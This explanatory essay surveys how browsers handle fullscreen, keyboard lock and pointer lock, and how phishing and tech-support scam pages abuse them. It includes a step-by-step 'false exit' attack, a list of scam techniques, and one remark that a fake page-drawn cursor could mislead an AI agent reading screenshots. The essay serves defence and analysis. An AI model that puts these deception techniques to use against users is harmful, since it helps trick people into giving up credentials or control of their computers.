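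Someone giving a presentation knows that the browser is in fullscreen, but the victim of a fake browser needs a reminder. Chrome can't distinguish them, because both are clicking and typing in a fullscreen page, so it treats both as if they remember that they are in fullscreen.

Firefox originally left fullscreen whenever the user moved to another window. This was safe but inconvenient for people who wanted a video on one monitor and their work on another. Mozilla's later security review, *Don't exit fullscreen when focusing window on different display*, describes a plan to keep the page fullscreen and repeat the four-second warning each time the user returned to it. The reviewers suspected that four seconds was longer than necessary. They considered one second, or a small permanent watermark if they could make it hard for a page to hide.

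In *The fullscreen reminder shows up every time that you switch to Firefox*, Akhgari complained in 2015 that the warning reappeared on every return to a fullscreen YouTube video. Tanvi Vyas described the attack that the warning was meant to prevent. When the user switches to another desktop, the fullscreen page changes into a picture of a browser. The user comes back, having forgotten about fullscreen, and mistakes the picture for the real browser.

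Verdi thought users didn't need a reminder after switching windows, because they had entered fullscreen by their own action, and noted that neither Chrome nor Edge repeated the warning at that point. If users did need this reminder, Verdi argued, they would also need one every few minutes in case they had walked away from the computer. Xidorn Quan answered that a page can detect when it has lost focus, and therefore when it is safe to change its appearance, but can't detect that someone has walked away unless it has access to the camera or microphone.

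Daniel Veditz, who worked on security at Mozilla, suggested a compromise in which the reminder would last two seconds at most and appear in place without sliding, since someone who had just chosen to switch windows wouldn't need as much time to notice it. Verdi replied that the people who most need a reminder are also the ones who would miss a less noticeable one. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to the short notice on entry that Verdi had designed.

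Akhgari mainly argued that the reminder protected against only one version of the attack. A page could go fullscreen, wait ten seconds for the notice to disappear, and then pretend to leave fullscreen, for instance in response to a prompt. The user would see what looked like an ordinary browser window again and would never have to switch away. Akhgari believed that browsers could do very little about this short of banning fullscreen. None of the other participants offered a way to stop it, and the complaint is still open.

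Verdi also doubted that attackers would bother with the trick, since Flash had made it possible for years and nobody used it. Scammers, in Verdi's view, found it easier to show a frightening message than to imitate a whole desktop. The second point has held up better than the first, since technical-support scams now use fullscreen, but mostly to display such a message.

Both companies' reasoning depends on the user having chosen fullscreen and being able to remember that choice. This is true of someone who clicked the fullscreen button on a video, but someone who clicked "Log in" didn't choose fullscreen and can remember only the notice, if they read it.

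### Differences between browsers

Firefox and Chrome now show similar information, but Firefox makes it easier to see again. In Verdi's design, moving the mouse to the top edge of the screen brings back the page's address and the exit button after half a second. The delay keeps the notice from getting in the way of whatever the page has put there. On a tablet, the user swipes down from the top. Earlier versions of Chrome's notice also reacted to the mouse at the top of the screen, but in the current code the mouse's position doesn't affect it.

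This difference matters for anyone who missed the notice or has forgotten it. A Firefox user with doubts can check the address without leaving fullscreen. But only a user who already has doubts will check, and a page could draw a fake notice at the top edge. An address shown there is therefore more trustworthy if it differs from the one in the fake browser than if it matches.

Safari shows an animation but no message, which SquareX complained about to Apple. This may not be true in every situation, because Safari's engine, WebKit, has at least one other warning, a "fullscreen phishing alert". Estes (2024), in *Don't show fullscreen phishing alert when Fullscreen API is disabled*, changed when WebKit displays this alert, but the entry gives no details of what triggers it or on which devices.

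| | Chrome | Firefox (2015 design) | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entry | Animation and notice | Fade through black, then notice | Animation |
| Names the site | Yes, by default | Yes | No |
| Length of notice | 4.5 seconds with fades | 3 seconds with movement | No notice |
| Exit button in notice | No | Yes | No notice |
| What brings it back | First input after 15 idle minutes | Mouse at the top edge, or returning to the window | No notice |

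The wording also depends on what developers think users already know. Firefox for Android used to tell people that they were in fullscreen mode. pollymce's *Improve messaging for fullscreen notifications* replaced this with an explanation of how to exit, because being in fullscreen "may be obvious". It is obvious to someone watching a film, but Chromium's security developers think users find it hard to tell whether they are in fullscreen. Even so, Chrome's message also explains only how to exit, leaving users to infer that they are in fullscreen.

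Firefox and Brave, a Chromium-based browser, also let users turn the notice off. People who watch a lot of video have good reason to do so, but the setting removes the notice for malicious pages too.

### How people miss the notice

A user can miss the notice simply by looking elsewhere for four seconds. The user has just clicked something, often in the middle of the page, and the notice appears near the top while the rest of the screen is changing. If the page waits a few seconds after the click, the user may be reading or looking at the keyboard when the notice appears. An attacker can also surround the notice with similar-looking clutter, as in Willison's Flash example. Chrome's opaque background makes the message easier to read but doesn't stop a page from putting clutter next to it.

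Chrome's developers also anticipated that a page might go fullscreen on one display while the user's cursor was on another. An older revision of Chromium checked for this when the notice was about to disappear, and showed the notice again once the user did something. The current code uses a more general rule based on whether the user interacted recently, regardless of where the cursor is.

On some platforms, a page can also go fullscreen and then bring up other elements on top of the notice, because Chromium doesn't fully control those elements, according to a comment in its code. On Windows, the operating system may place several windows in its topmost group, and one of them could end up above the notice. Chromium changed how it creates the notice on Windows to prevent this, but the change was a workaround, and the developers left a reminder in the code that their windowing system should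 follow the finer layers.

On phones and tablets, the notice could end up partly out of sight if the window's height shrank while it was showing. Anything that resized the window could cause this, even without an attacker. Chromium on Android fixed the problem by moving the notice whenever the layout changed.

Fullscreen flaws are still being reported. Debian's *CVE-2026-84356*, an entry in the Linux distribution's list of known vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Chrome before version 152 that let a crafted page fake the address bar in fullscreen. Chromium rated it Low severity. Debian's *CVE-2026-84330* describes the same kind of fakery in Chrome on Android, which Chromium rated Medium and fixed in the same version. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-8561* describes another Medium flaw, involving incorrect security information in fullscreen, that affected Chrome before a version 148 update. These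 short entries don't explain the techniques, so it isn't clear whether any of the flaws involved covering the notice.

### Does it matter if a page covers the notice?

According to its fullscreen FAQ, Chromium doesn't count a partly covered notice as a security issue. It rates covering the notice completely as a low-severity issue at most, because this does no harm unless the attacker combines it with other tactics. Chromium takes much the same view of a page that makes users believe they have left fullscreen, reasoning that the weakness lies in fullscreen itself and that one site's trick adds only marginally to it. Akhgari argued something close to this at Mozilla in 2015.

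The argument is that malicious sites already succeed in fullscreen while the notice works as intended, so a trick that hides the notice gives them little extra. On this view, the developers' time is better spent on improving fullscreen for everyone than on fixing each trick separately. That conclusion makes sense for a team with limited time, and the notice's timing supports the first claim. The notice disappears by itself after four and a half seconds, so an attacker who wants it gone only has to wait.

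But the first step also implies that the notice doesn't protect most victims, because hiding it completely would make almost no difference to an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the comment in the source code, which describes the notice as Chromium's only defence against the same attacks. According to the FAQ, Chrome has other cues, such as the animation, so the two don't contradict each other outright. The animation may show users that something changed, but it can't show them which site caused it.

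The case for a low rating was stronger when the notice only told users how to leave fullscreen, because someone who missed it could still guess that Escape would work. Chrome's notice now includes the site's name, so a page that covers it also hides the only true statement on the screen about whose page it is. In the Figma example, this would remove the only visible evidence that the address bar is fake.

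Another browser vendor rated the loss of the notice much higher. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-13132* describes a browser in which a site could go fullscreen after a click without showing a notice, and scores the flaw 7.4 out of 10 (High). According to the entry, users could be misled about which site they were on if the page drew a fake address bar. Chromium's "Low" comes from the project's own scale, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable, but the Medium flaw in Chrome 148 scored 5.4 on the ten-point scale. The vendors disagree about how serious it is for a user to lose the notice, and neither rating is based on a measurement of how many people read it.

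Chromium's developers plan to improve the notice and to make sure that the real browser interface appears in "sensitive security scenarios". The second change could make users rely less on memory, because the real address would appear when they need it instead of several minutes earlier. It resembles the thin address bar that Mozilla turned down, without the constant interruptions. The difficulty is recognising when to show the interface. The browser can detect an ordinary password box on a page, but in SquareX's attack the victim's browser may receive only a picture and a series of key presses.

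## Does Escape always get the user out?

Pressing Escape ends page fullscreen in every major desktop browser, unless the page has requested keyboard lock. In that case, the user has to hold the key down to exit, and published figures for the required time range from half a second to two seconds. A shorter press goes to the page, and a malicious page can respond by imitating an exit while staying in fullscreen.

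### Why the browser handles Escape before the page does

The WHATWG standard calls for an exit "that always works" but leaves the choice of key to each browser. Pieters (2026), who has worked on the keyboard lock part of the standard, knows of no desktop browser that uses anything other than Escape.

A web page's script can normally detect a key press and cancel the browser's response to it by calling a function named preventDefault(). A web-based text editor can use this to save a document when the user presses Ctrl+S. If Escape worked the same way, a hostile page could stay fullscreen with one line of code, so the browser has to act on Escape before the page receives the key press.

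The source code of Chromium (2015) shows how Chrome handles Escape. Key presses pass through a part of the browser that manages fullscreen, keyboard lock and pointer lock. If the key is Escape and one of these modes is on, the browser ends that mode and doesn't send the key press to the page. One press can end both fullscreen and pointer lock.

A page also can't make the user press Escape repeatedly by stacking fullscreen elements. Under the standard, a user's request to exit ends fullscreen for all of them, while a script that calls exitFullscreen() takes only the top one out of fullscreen.

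People also use Escape to close dialogs inside a page. Chrome for Developers' *Better full screen mode with the Keyboard Lock API* gives the example of a player who presses Escape to cancel a dialog in a game and drops out of fullscreen instead. The standard requires that exiting fullscreen take precedence over "close watchers", the mechanism through which a page's dialogs and menus respond to Escape. With keyboard lock, a short press closes the game's dialog and only a long press leaves fullscreen.

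Even without keyboard lock, an operating system dialog can receive the Escape keypress before the browser does. WICG's editors note that a fullscreen page doesn't have keyboard focus while such a dialog has it. Escape would then presumably close the dialog and leave the page fullscreen, so the user would have to press it again.

Escape can also work too slowly to help much. Some of the scam pages that text/plain describes flood the browser with internal messages to slow it down. A user who presses Escape and sees nothing happen may believe the page's claim that the computer is under attack. Leaving fullscreen also doesn't close the page. When the user tries to close the tab, the scam page triggers the browser's own confirmation dialog, and the tab stays open until the user presses "Leave".

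### Limiting what people can type

An exit key helps only people who know they are in fullscreen. To protect everyone else, Mozilla restricted letter and number keys in fullscreen until May 2012, when Pearce replaced the restriction with the approval prompt because games needed those keys.

Five months later, Aboukhadijeh (2012) suggested that browsers block all interaction with a fullscreen page until the user responded to the notification, but only if the page needed the whole keyboard. This would not affect most games and videos. The fake bank page had started a discussion on a W3C mailing list, where Wayne Carr of Intel wanted the block to apply to every fullscreen page.

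Under this proposal, an ordinary fullscreen call would give the page only the space bar, the arrow keys and perhaps some modifier keys such as Ctrl. The browser would show a notice that could fade. Aboukhadijeh estimated that this would be enough for 90% of uses, including video players, slideshows and simple games. A page that needed more keys could add the option ALLOW_KEYBOARD_INPUT to its call. The browser would then display a prominent dialog and block typing and clicks in the page until the user chose "Allow". Escape would remain reserved in both cases.

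Flash Player already worked roughly this way from version 11.3, with a "normal" fullscreen mode that blocked typing and an "interactive" mode that required the user's consent. Safari also limited the keyboard at the time, and Aboukhadijeh thought this was why it showed no notice.

Another participant, Jonas Sicking, had argued against putting rules about notices and dialogs into the standard. Sicking reasoned that sites can't detect these, so browser makers should be free to experiment and improve them. Sites can detect whether they receive typed letters, and Sicking accepted that a rule about this belonged in the standard. Aboukhadijeh's proposal involved both kinds of rule, since whether a site received those keys would depend on a dialog.

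The proposal would have hindered the attack on Figma users. The attacker's page needs the victim to type a password, so clicking "Log in" would have opened a dialog about fullscreen and the keyboard. Some victims would have clicked "Allow", but the dialog would have appeared when the danger began and stayed until they answered.

It would not have stopped attacks that need no typing, such as a fake bank's PIN keypad. Pearce had raised the same problem but thought one possible exception, a video that received no clicks or key presses while fullscreen, was "probably safe enough".

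Browser makers kept full typing in fullscreen for the sake of games, and later dropped the approval prompts. Today's standard has an option that resembles Aboukhadijeh's but has the opposite default. Every fullscreen page can receive ordinary typing, and a page uses the option to request Escape and browser shortcuts as well.

### Two ways to lock the keyboard

Games need some of the shortcuts that browsers reserve for themselves. A commenter in Mozilla's bug tracker explained that Chrome deliberately withheld shortcuts such as Ctrl+W from pages so that a badly behaved page couldn't stop users from closing or changing tabs. The comment is under an old request that later pointed to the WICG draft.

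Chrome released the WICG version of keyboard lock on 24 July 2018, and Edge followed in January 2020. A script calls navigator.keyboard.lock() with a list of keys, or with no list to request every available key. Listing the W key also captures combinations such as Ctrl+W. The call has no effect until the page is fullscreen. The WICG specification recommends calling it before entering fullscreen, because otherwise the user may see one notice for fullscreen and another for the lock.

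Chrome notifies the user whenever a page locks Escape. According to the code in Chromium (2018), if a page locks Escape when it is already fullscreen, the browser shows the fullscreen notice again with the instruction to press and hold the key. WICG also advises developers to lock Escape only if they need it and to keep its usual function of leaving the current state, but nothing enforces this advice.

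In the WHATWG version, the page requests fullscreen and the keyboard lock together by adding the option `keyboardLock: "browser"` to its fullscreen call. The page can't specify which keys to lock. Pieters said during the draft's review that each browser should decide which keys stay reserved. The lock belongs to the fullscreen element and ends when that element leaves fullscreen.

Safari 26.4 introduced this form in March 2026. According to WebKit's announcement, Safari also releases the lock when the user switches tabs, and only pages served over HTTPS can use it. Firefox 151 followed in May, on desktop only, as Vandolder had planned.

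In Safari, a page has to cancel each press of Escape with preventDefault() to stay in fullscreen, but Firefox doesn't require this. *Align fullscreen keyboard lock implementation with the spec* (Pieters, 2026) also reports that Safari records the lock for the whole document instead of the single element, so the recorded state can be wrong when several elements go fullscreen. These differences inconvenience developers but give users little protection, since an attacker can add the preventDefault() call.

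The two forms are likely to coexist for some time. Jägenstedt reported no interest from Google in implementing the WHATWG version, and Pieters wrote that Mozilla does not plan to support Chrome's.

In Chrome and Safari, either form of lock now mainly gives a page the Escape key. Both browsers already give fullscreen pages the browser shortcuts without any lock, according to a comment that Jägenstedt replied to in May 2026. Mozilla chose not to copy this because its developers worried about pages taking the keys that open and close tabs, and wanted at least some way to warn users (Rosylight, 2026).

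### Keys that no page can take

Apart from Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, which the operating system handles before any application, the protected keys depend on the browser and the operating system.

Vandolder lists F11, and Cmd+Ctrl+F on a Mac, as shortcuts that Firefox will never let a page block, because they end fullscreen. Firefox also protects the operating system's shortcuts for switching applications. In *Fullscreen Keyboard Lock does not intercept ctrl+tab*, intelfx, who was building a web page for controlling remote computers, was disappointed that it could not receive Alt+Tab. Pieters answered that developers had to weigh remote desktops against the risk from hostile pages. Firefox's developers did agree to let pages receive Ctrl+Tab, which switches browser tabs, and added the change to version 151 before its release.

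The keys that a page can capture in Chrome depend on the operating system. On a Mac, pages can capture browser shortcuts such as Cmd+T but not system shortcuts such as Cmd+Tab. According to jamiewalch (2025), capturing Cmd+Tab would require an accessibility permission that Chromium's developers did not want the browser to have. On Linux with the GNOME desktop, intelfx found that Chromium can capture system shortcuts too, but GNOME prompts the user for permission. The page can't prevent this prompt, because the request goes to the desktop.

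### How long is a long press?

The WICG draft sets the time a user must hold Escape at two seconds, and the Chrome for Developers guide gives the same figure for Chrome. The guide is wrong or out of date, because Chromium's code sets the time at 1.5 seconds and Pieters measured 1.5 seconds in Chrome in April 2026. For Safari, WebKit's announcement gives 1.5 seconds, but Pieters measured only half a second.

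| Browser | Hold according to its makers' announcement or guide | Hold in code or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds (code and test) |
| Safari | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds (test) |
| Firefox | No figure in the plan or release notes | No published measurement |

The Safari measurement comes from one person's test of one version, but the same person's Chrome result exactly matches Chrome's code, which is a reason to trust the Safari measurement. The WHATWG standard does not specify how long Escape must be held. The shared tests in web-platform-tests hold it for five seconds, which is longer than any of these figures.

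Browser makers have to decide how long a user must hold Escape to get out. If the required time is short, a player who holds the key for a moment may leave the game by accident, but if it is long, someone trying to get away from a scam page may let go too soon and think the key doesn't work.

Both Chrome and Firefox try to help people who release Escape too soon. In Chrome, pressing Escape three times within one second brings back the notice with the instruction to hold the key. Chromium's code also contains an option that brings the notice back after the user has held Escape for half a second, with one second still to go. The same option also lets a long press of Escape end browser fullscreen. In Firefox, Vandolder planned a warning that appears after three quick presses or one long press.

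These reminders suit a frustrated user who keeps pressing Escape, but someone who presses it once and believes it worked will not see them.

### Mozilla's objection to Chrome's form

In Mozilla's public discussion of the WICG keyboard lock draft in 2019, Mozilla's Martin Thomson called the feature broadly reasonable but doubted that holding Escape was enough of a signal that the user wanted to exit. People who want to leave also press the key repeatedly, and Thomson thought browsers should treat that as a request to exit. Firefox 151 adopted only part of this idea, since three quick presses show a warning but don't end fullscreen.

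Thomson objected most to letting pages choose which keys to capture. A site could capture some shortcuts but leave Ctrl+W alone, then add it once the user was used to closing the tab that way. Pressing Ctrl+W would then send the key press to the page instead of closing the tab. An on-or-off lock avoids this and is easier to explain in a notice.

The timing of the lock was another problem. Firefox shows an explanation when a page enters fullscreen, but Chrome's version lets a page lock the keyboard later, as a separate step. The browser then has to show a second notice to a user who may have stopped paying attention. Thomson also worried that, after a single click, a site could use the Windows key to fake a takeover of the whole system, and suggested that pressing this key should end both fullscreen and the lock.

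Thomson saw no important changes in a revised draft in 2020, and Mozilla's contributors proposed classifying the feature as harmful. In 2023 Jesup wrote that the objections still appeared to be unanswered, and that the draft looked as if it had been written after Chrome had already built the feature. Thomson had meanwhile sketched a small addition to the Fullscreen API as an alternative. The WHATWG version follows that approach, with one request and no list of keys.

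This addresses Thomson's complaints about consistency and timing, but not what a page can do with a short press of Escape, which is the same in both forms. In August 2024 Pieters posted a link in the discussion to text/plain's article on scam pages, as an example of an attack that combines fullscreen and keyboard lock.

### Does Chrome ask for permission?

By default, it doesn't. Since the rollback, the permission prompt has stayed switched off in Chromium's code.

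When Xu announced the plan to bring the prompt back for keyboard lock only, the team intended to test first whether more people on legitimate sites would grant permission. In March 2025 the developer Stefan Benicke saw a new version in Canary, Chrome's test release, with the text "Override some keys on your keyboard, like Esc". Benicke thought ordinary users would not understand why an app needed this. The prompt didn't mention that the override applied only in fullscreen, or that holding Escape would still exit fullscreen.

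The prompt is disabled by default in Chromium's *features.cc* (2020), both in version 139 and in the project's main code. With the prompt off, Chromium grants the lock as soon as a fullscreen page requests it. Google can turn such settings on remotely for some users, so an experiment could still be running.

Google's documentation contradicts the code. Steiner's page, last updated in November 2025, still lists keyboard lock and pointer lock as requiring permission from Chrome 131 onward. Anyone who relied on it would expect Chrome to ask the user before a page could capture the Escape key.

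### The false exit

In 2011 Jesse expected that advice on checking which site one is on would have to begin with pressing Escape. Pressing Escape would have worked against a scam described in Microsoft's *Breaking down a notably sophisticated tech support scam M.O* (2017). The scam page filled the screen and drew a fake browser, with Microsoft's support address and a green security indicator in its address bar. Leaving fullscreen revealed the real browser around the fake one.

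A page with keyboard lock can prepare for that check. The attack would work like this:

1. The user clicks something on the page, which goes fullscreen and locks Escape in the same step.
2. The browser shows its notice, if it has one. The page displays something that obviously fills the screen, such as a video, and waits for the notice to disappear.
3. The user taps Escape to leave.
4. Because the press is shorter than the hold time, the browser passes it to the page and stays in fullscreen.
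5. The page replaces the video with a drawing of an ordinary browser window, including tabs, an address bar and the edge of the desktop.

The user presses Escape and the screen changes as expected, but the address bar that appears is part of the page and can show any address. Chrome and Firefox display nothing, because a single tap of the key doesn't trigger their reminders. The fake window might look more trustworthy than one that had been there from the start, since the user seems to have brought it back.

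Akhgari described a page that pretends to leave fullscreen in response to a prompt. Keyboard lock makes this trick more effective because the page can pretend to leave when the user presses Escape. The rules for keyboard lock allow this attack, but neither Microsoft nor text/plain describes criminals using it. The scam pages that text/plain reports use the lock simply to make people hold Escape, and they put text in a black box near the top of the screen so that the browser's instruction is easy to overlook.

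The page's drawing would also have to be convincing. The page has no access to the user's other windows or bookmarks, so a person who remembers them may notice that something is missing. A fake window that covers nearly the whole screen would leave fewer details to get wrong. If Pieters's measurement is right, the trick is less dependable in Safari, because holding Escape for half a second ends fullscreen there, and a slow press would really let the user out.

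A user who doubts that a window is real can test it by holding Escape for several seconds, even if the screen changes sooner. The page receives the key press immediately, so it could fake an exit after one second, before Chrome really exits at 1.5 seconds. If the page is still fullscreen, the long press brings back the real browser interface, and the window drawn by the page appears inside it with its own address bar. The user has to check promptly, because some scam pages return to fullscreen at the next click or key press.

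In Firefox, the user can also check whether a window is real by pressing F11, which a page can't block. F11 hides the address bar in a real window, but if a fullscreen page is imitating a window, it ends fullscreen and shows the real address bar. On a Mac, Cmd+Tab opens the system's own list of running applications, and on Windows, Ctrl+Alt+Delete opens a system screen from which the user can close the browser.

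Ordinary browser shortcuts don't reliably show whether the browser interface on screen is real. When someone presses Ctrl+T, a fullscreen page may receive the key and draw a fake new tab. If the page shows a live view of the attacker's remote browser, it can pass the key on, and the remote browser will open a real tab. intelfx asked Mozilla to support passing keys on in this way for legitimate remote control, because people who control a distant computer expect their keys to act on the screen they can see.

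## What does pointer lock add to the deception?

Pointer lock lets a page that imitates the browser in fullscreen draw a false cursor as well. During a lock, the user can't move the real cursor to another monitor, the taskbar or the browser's controls. Pressing Escape normally ends the lock. However, a page that is already fullscreen can start one without another click, and Chrome starts some locks without showing a message.

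### What happens to the mouse

When pointer lock begins, the browser hides the cursor, records its position and sends all mouse input to one element. Under W3C's draft of February 2026, it also stops sending events that need a cursor, such as the one sent when the cursor moves over a button. The window keeps focus whatever the user does with the mouse, so a click can't bring another application forward.

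Mouse events normally report the cursor's position (screenX and screenY) and how far it has moved since the last event (movementX and movementY). During a lock, the position is frozen but the movement values continue. Suppose a page fills a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and locks the pointer when the user clicks at (960, 700), counting from the top left corner. The user then moves the mouse up and to the left in two steps:

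| | Reported position | Reported movement | Start plus all movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock begins | (960, 700) | none | (960, 700) |
| First step | (960, 700) | (−100, −200) | (860, 500) |
| Second step | (960, 700) | (−200, −400) | (660, 100) |

The page can calculate the values in the last column, which the browser doesn't report. When the lock ends, the system cursor reappears at (960, 700), about 671 pixels from where the user would expect it.

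### A cursor drawn by the page

With those calculated positions, a page can draw a cursor that follows the mouse. The W3C draft suggests this for games that need to keep the cursor inside the playing area, and includes sample code. When the user clicks, the code finds the element under the drawn cursor and sends it an artificial click. Browsers might not let an artificial click do everything a real one does, but the page's own scripts can respond to it.

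A dishonest page could change the calculation so that a click lands on a different element from the one under the arrow the page has drawn. This would mislead a person checking where a click will land, and it might also mislead an AI agent that looks for the cursor in a screenshot.

Pointer lock adds little to the deception when a page is already fullscreen, because the page controls everything the user can click and decides what each click does. The page can also hide the real cursor with CSS and draw its own without pointer lock. But the hidden cursor can still move to a second monitor or reach the edge of the screen, and pointer lock prevents both.

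In Firefox, moving the mouse to the top edge of a fullscreen page brings back a notice with the real address and an exit button. In 2016, while Mozilla was designing a separate warning for pointer lock, xidorn noted in *Get rid of permission requirement for PointerLock API* that users couldn't bring the warning back during a lock. Dale Harvey, who wrote the change, saw no point in giving the warning an exit button when the page controlled the cursor. The same limits presumably apply to the fullscreen notice, so users can't check the address with the mouse while the pointer is locked.

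### Getting the cursor back

W3C requires browsers to always provide a gesture for exiting pointer lock, and browsers use the Escape key. One press normally ends fullscreen as well. Scheib (2017), who built pointer lock for Chrome, explained that if it ended only pointer lock, users might get their cursor back and not realise they were still in fullscreen. They might not even be able to tell the system cursor from one drawn by the page.

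Keyboard lock weakens this protection, because in Chromium's code a short press of Escape then doesn't release the pointer. Under W3C's draft, Escape should still release it, but in April 2026 Pieters proposed an exception for games that use Escape to open a menu. The two options were to let the page cancel the release or to end the lock only after a long press. Ahmed (2026), an editor of the draft, preferred the long press. Either option would let a hostile page keep the cursor hidden after a short press of Escape.

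The browser must also release the pointer when its window or the tab loses focus, so switching to another application ends the lock. But if the page's own script exits fullscreen, the draft generally requires the lock to continue, so the user sees the real address bar but has no cursor to reach it. A site can prevent an embedded frame from locking the pointer by sandboxing it (loading it with restricted powers).

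These safeguards have failed in Firefox several times. Mozilla (2016) fixed a flaw that let a page combine fullscreen and pointer lock requests with closing windows to create a lock that users could end only by shutting down the browser. Mozilla rated the flaw High and warned that attackers could use it to fake the browser interface. Later, sourc7 showed in *requestPointerLock not called from short running user-generated event handler* that a badly timed lock request allowed clickjacking across tabs, in which a click meant for one site acts on another. Firefox 128 added a further fix that releases the pointer when one of the browser's own pop-ups is open, and ma1 copied this fix into a related browser in *fixup! Bug 1743329*.

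### Locking again without a click

Many games switch constantly between a menu, which needs a cursor, and a 3D view, which needs pointer lock. To make this easier, W3C's current draft drops the user activation requirement once a page has released a lock through its own script. Read literally, the draft exempts the page from then on after a single release, even if the user ends a later lock with Escape.

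W3C's July 2022 draft was stricter. It required user activation to lock the pointer again even when the page itself had released it. A request made immediately after the user's exit gesture had to fail even with user activation, so that a malicious site could not trap people by locking the pointer repeatedly. The current draft's procedure for granting a lock has no step that rejects such requests.

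Chromium (2015) has its own version of the rule, in code its developers still maintain. The exemption applies only if the page, not the user, ended the most recent lock. After the user presses Escape, the page needs new user activation and must wait 1.25 seconds. However, Chromium drops both conditions for a page in fullscreen, on the grounds that entering fullscreen already required user activation. Firefox doesn't require a click in fullscreen either, judging by an error message that Cáceres (2020) quoted. WebKit (2017) also changed Safari's engine so that a page that unlocks the pointer can lock it again without a new user action.

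Chrome may also leave out the message. A comment in Chromium's code describes a silent lock as one "with no notification to user". A lock is silent only if the page released the previous one itself and Chrome has already shown a notice for its full time. When choosing a notice, Chrome checks for a silent lock before it checks for keyboard lock, so during a silent lock in fullscreen it chooses no notice and the instruction to press and hold Escape doesn't appear. The optional reminder for people who have held Escape for half a second depends on the same choice, so it would not appear either.

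Scheib wrote in 2017 that Chrome showed no message in these cases to avoid annoying players. Someone on the same mailing list had complained that a black box telling players to press Escape would cover their view every time they came back from a game's menu. Replying to a report about abuse, Scheib (2020) said the exit instructions should stay visible if a page locks and unlocks the pointer rapidly, but Chromium's code doesn't guarantee that. As with the fullscreen notice, Chrome relies on users to read the first message and remember it.

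Mozilla treated pointer lock without a notification as a vulnerability. Launchpad's *CVE 2019 11754* describes a flaw in Firefox before version 69.0.1 that gave users no notification of pointer lock and could let a malicious site confuse them. This omission was more serious than Chrome's because Firefox showed no message even for the first lock. But when a page is already fullscreen, neither browser shows a new message for an ordinary pointer lock, so the user gets no explanation for the missing cursor in the mode where a page can most easily imitate a browser.

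### Why Firefox stopped asking

Browsers were more cautious about pointer lock at first. According to Chromium's *Mouse Lock (Pointer Lock)*, Chrome 16 allowed it only in fullscreen and, on sites it didn't trust, only after the user had confirmed fullscreen. When Mozilla later extended pointer lock to pages outside fullscreen, it planned to ask the user's permission. The reviewers in Mozilla's *Security/Reviews/Mouse-Pointer Lock* had trouble wording the question, because "pointer lock" meant little even to people who had seen games use it.

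In 2016, xidorn proposed removing Firefox's permission prompt for pointer lock. Firefox already allowed pointer lock in fullscreen without asking, and Chrome had removed its own prompt. Users who had permanently approved a site still had to click again before the lock worked. Removing the prompt would also simplify the code that connected pointer lock with fullscreen.

Daniel Veditz, reviewing the proposal for security, worried about "an ESC/pointerlock battle that the user can't win", with the page retaking the pointer before the user could reach the tab's close button. Veditz suggested ignoring new requests for about two seconds after an exit, or bringing back the prompt after a few attempts. xidorn answered that pages could not capture Escape and needed user input to lock the pointer. Veditz accepted this, as long as pressing Escape did not count as user input.

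xidorn also offered to keep a message on the screen throughout the lock. Veditz thought people would hate it and that it would do little good, because victims of this kind of harassment already know they are trapped. To prevent deception with a fake cursor, Veditz relied on the message at the start and on the release of the pointer when the page loses focus.

Firefox 50 therefore replaced the prompt with a three-second warning. The warning names the site and adds "has control of your pointer. Press Esc to take back control" (Tot, 2016, *QA/Pointer Lock API Improvement*). If the page also requests fullscreen, Firefox shows only the fullscreen warning.

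Both conditions that had reassured Veditz later failed. *Website can re-enter fullscreen on ESC key and trap user in fullscreen* (emz, 2020) showed that Firefox did count Escape as user input, so a page could re-enter fullscreen on the same key press that had ended it. Mozilla fixed this in Firefox 77 by excluding Escape, as Chrome's engine already did. The other condition, that pages could not capture Escape, stopped holding when Firefox 151 added keyboard lock.

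### How support scams combine the modes

A Microsoft program manager who had worked on Edge described in 2023 how technical-support scams use these features together:

1. The user clicks anywhere on the page or presses a key, and the page fills the screen.
2. A black box of text near the top centre distracts the user from the browser's notice.
3. Pointer lock hides the cursor.
4. Keyboard lock captures short presses of Escape.
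5. If the user gets out anyway, the next click or key press in the page makes it fullscreen again.

The page can re-enter fullscreen because each click gives it new user activation. This also lets it avoid Chromium's 1.25-second wait, which doesn't apply in fullscreen, so a single click can restore fullscreen and the page can then lock the pointer immediately. Someone who goes straight to the tab's close button doesn't give the page that click, though a confirmation dialog may still appear.

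In these scams, pointer lock mainly makes the computer seem broken and harder to control. The 2023 description doesn't mention a cursor drawn by the page, and Xu's team at Chrome found that attackers abuse pointer lock less than keyboard lock. So although pointer lock lets a page draw a false cursor, there is little sign that criminals depend on this.

### Which remedies did browsers adopt?

The program manager thought browsers let pages return to fullscreen much too easily. He argued that after a user leaves fullscreen by hand, the site should need something more explicit than a click to return, such as a permission prompt. He also suggested automatically refusing fullscreen on sites the user doesn't visit regularly. Drawing on a Malwarebytes browser extension that looked for scam pages by watching which browser features they used, he thought blocking those features might be reasonable on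 many sites.

Chrome does not appear to have adopted the first two. In Chromium's code from October 2025, the function that decides whether a tab may enter fullscreen checks only that the tab is active, not whether the user has just left fullscreen or has visited the site before.

The third idea has had more success. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, announced that Chrome 137 would treat the use of keyboard lock as one possible sign of a scam. A language model on the user's device then examines the page, and Google's Safe Browsing service determines whether to show a warning. Only users who have chosen Enhanced Protection get this check directly. Running the model on the device helps because, by Google's count, the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, which is often too short for a blocklist to catch it.

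Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) describes a vision model in Edge that runs on the user's computer and checks the screen for fullscreen scams. Microsoft has turned it on by default on most Windows and Mac devices. According to Microsoft's support site, when the model flags a possible scam, Edge leaves fullscreen, stops the sound and shows a warning with a thumbnail of the page. This brings back the real address bar even if the user hasn't noticed anything wrong or doesn't remember which key exits fullscreen.

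Microsoft's examples are alarming pages, such as fake virus alerts, blue screens and police notices. The model might be much less likely to flag a fake browser showing an ordinary bank login. Microsoft gives no figures for how many scams the model misses.

Scammers still use the technique despite these measures. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) describes CypherLoc, a scam kit that fills the screen, hides the cursor and locks the browser again whenever the victim tries to regain control. Barracuda doesn't say whether the kit hides the cursor with pointer lock or with ordinary styling. The company, which sells security products, counted about 2.8 million attacks using the kit between the start of 2026 and 20 May, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks browsers stopped or how many people called the phone number on the screen.

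## What is different when the browser runs in kiosk mode?

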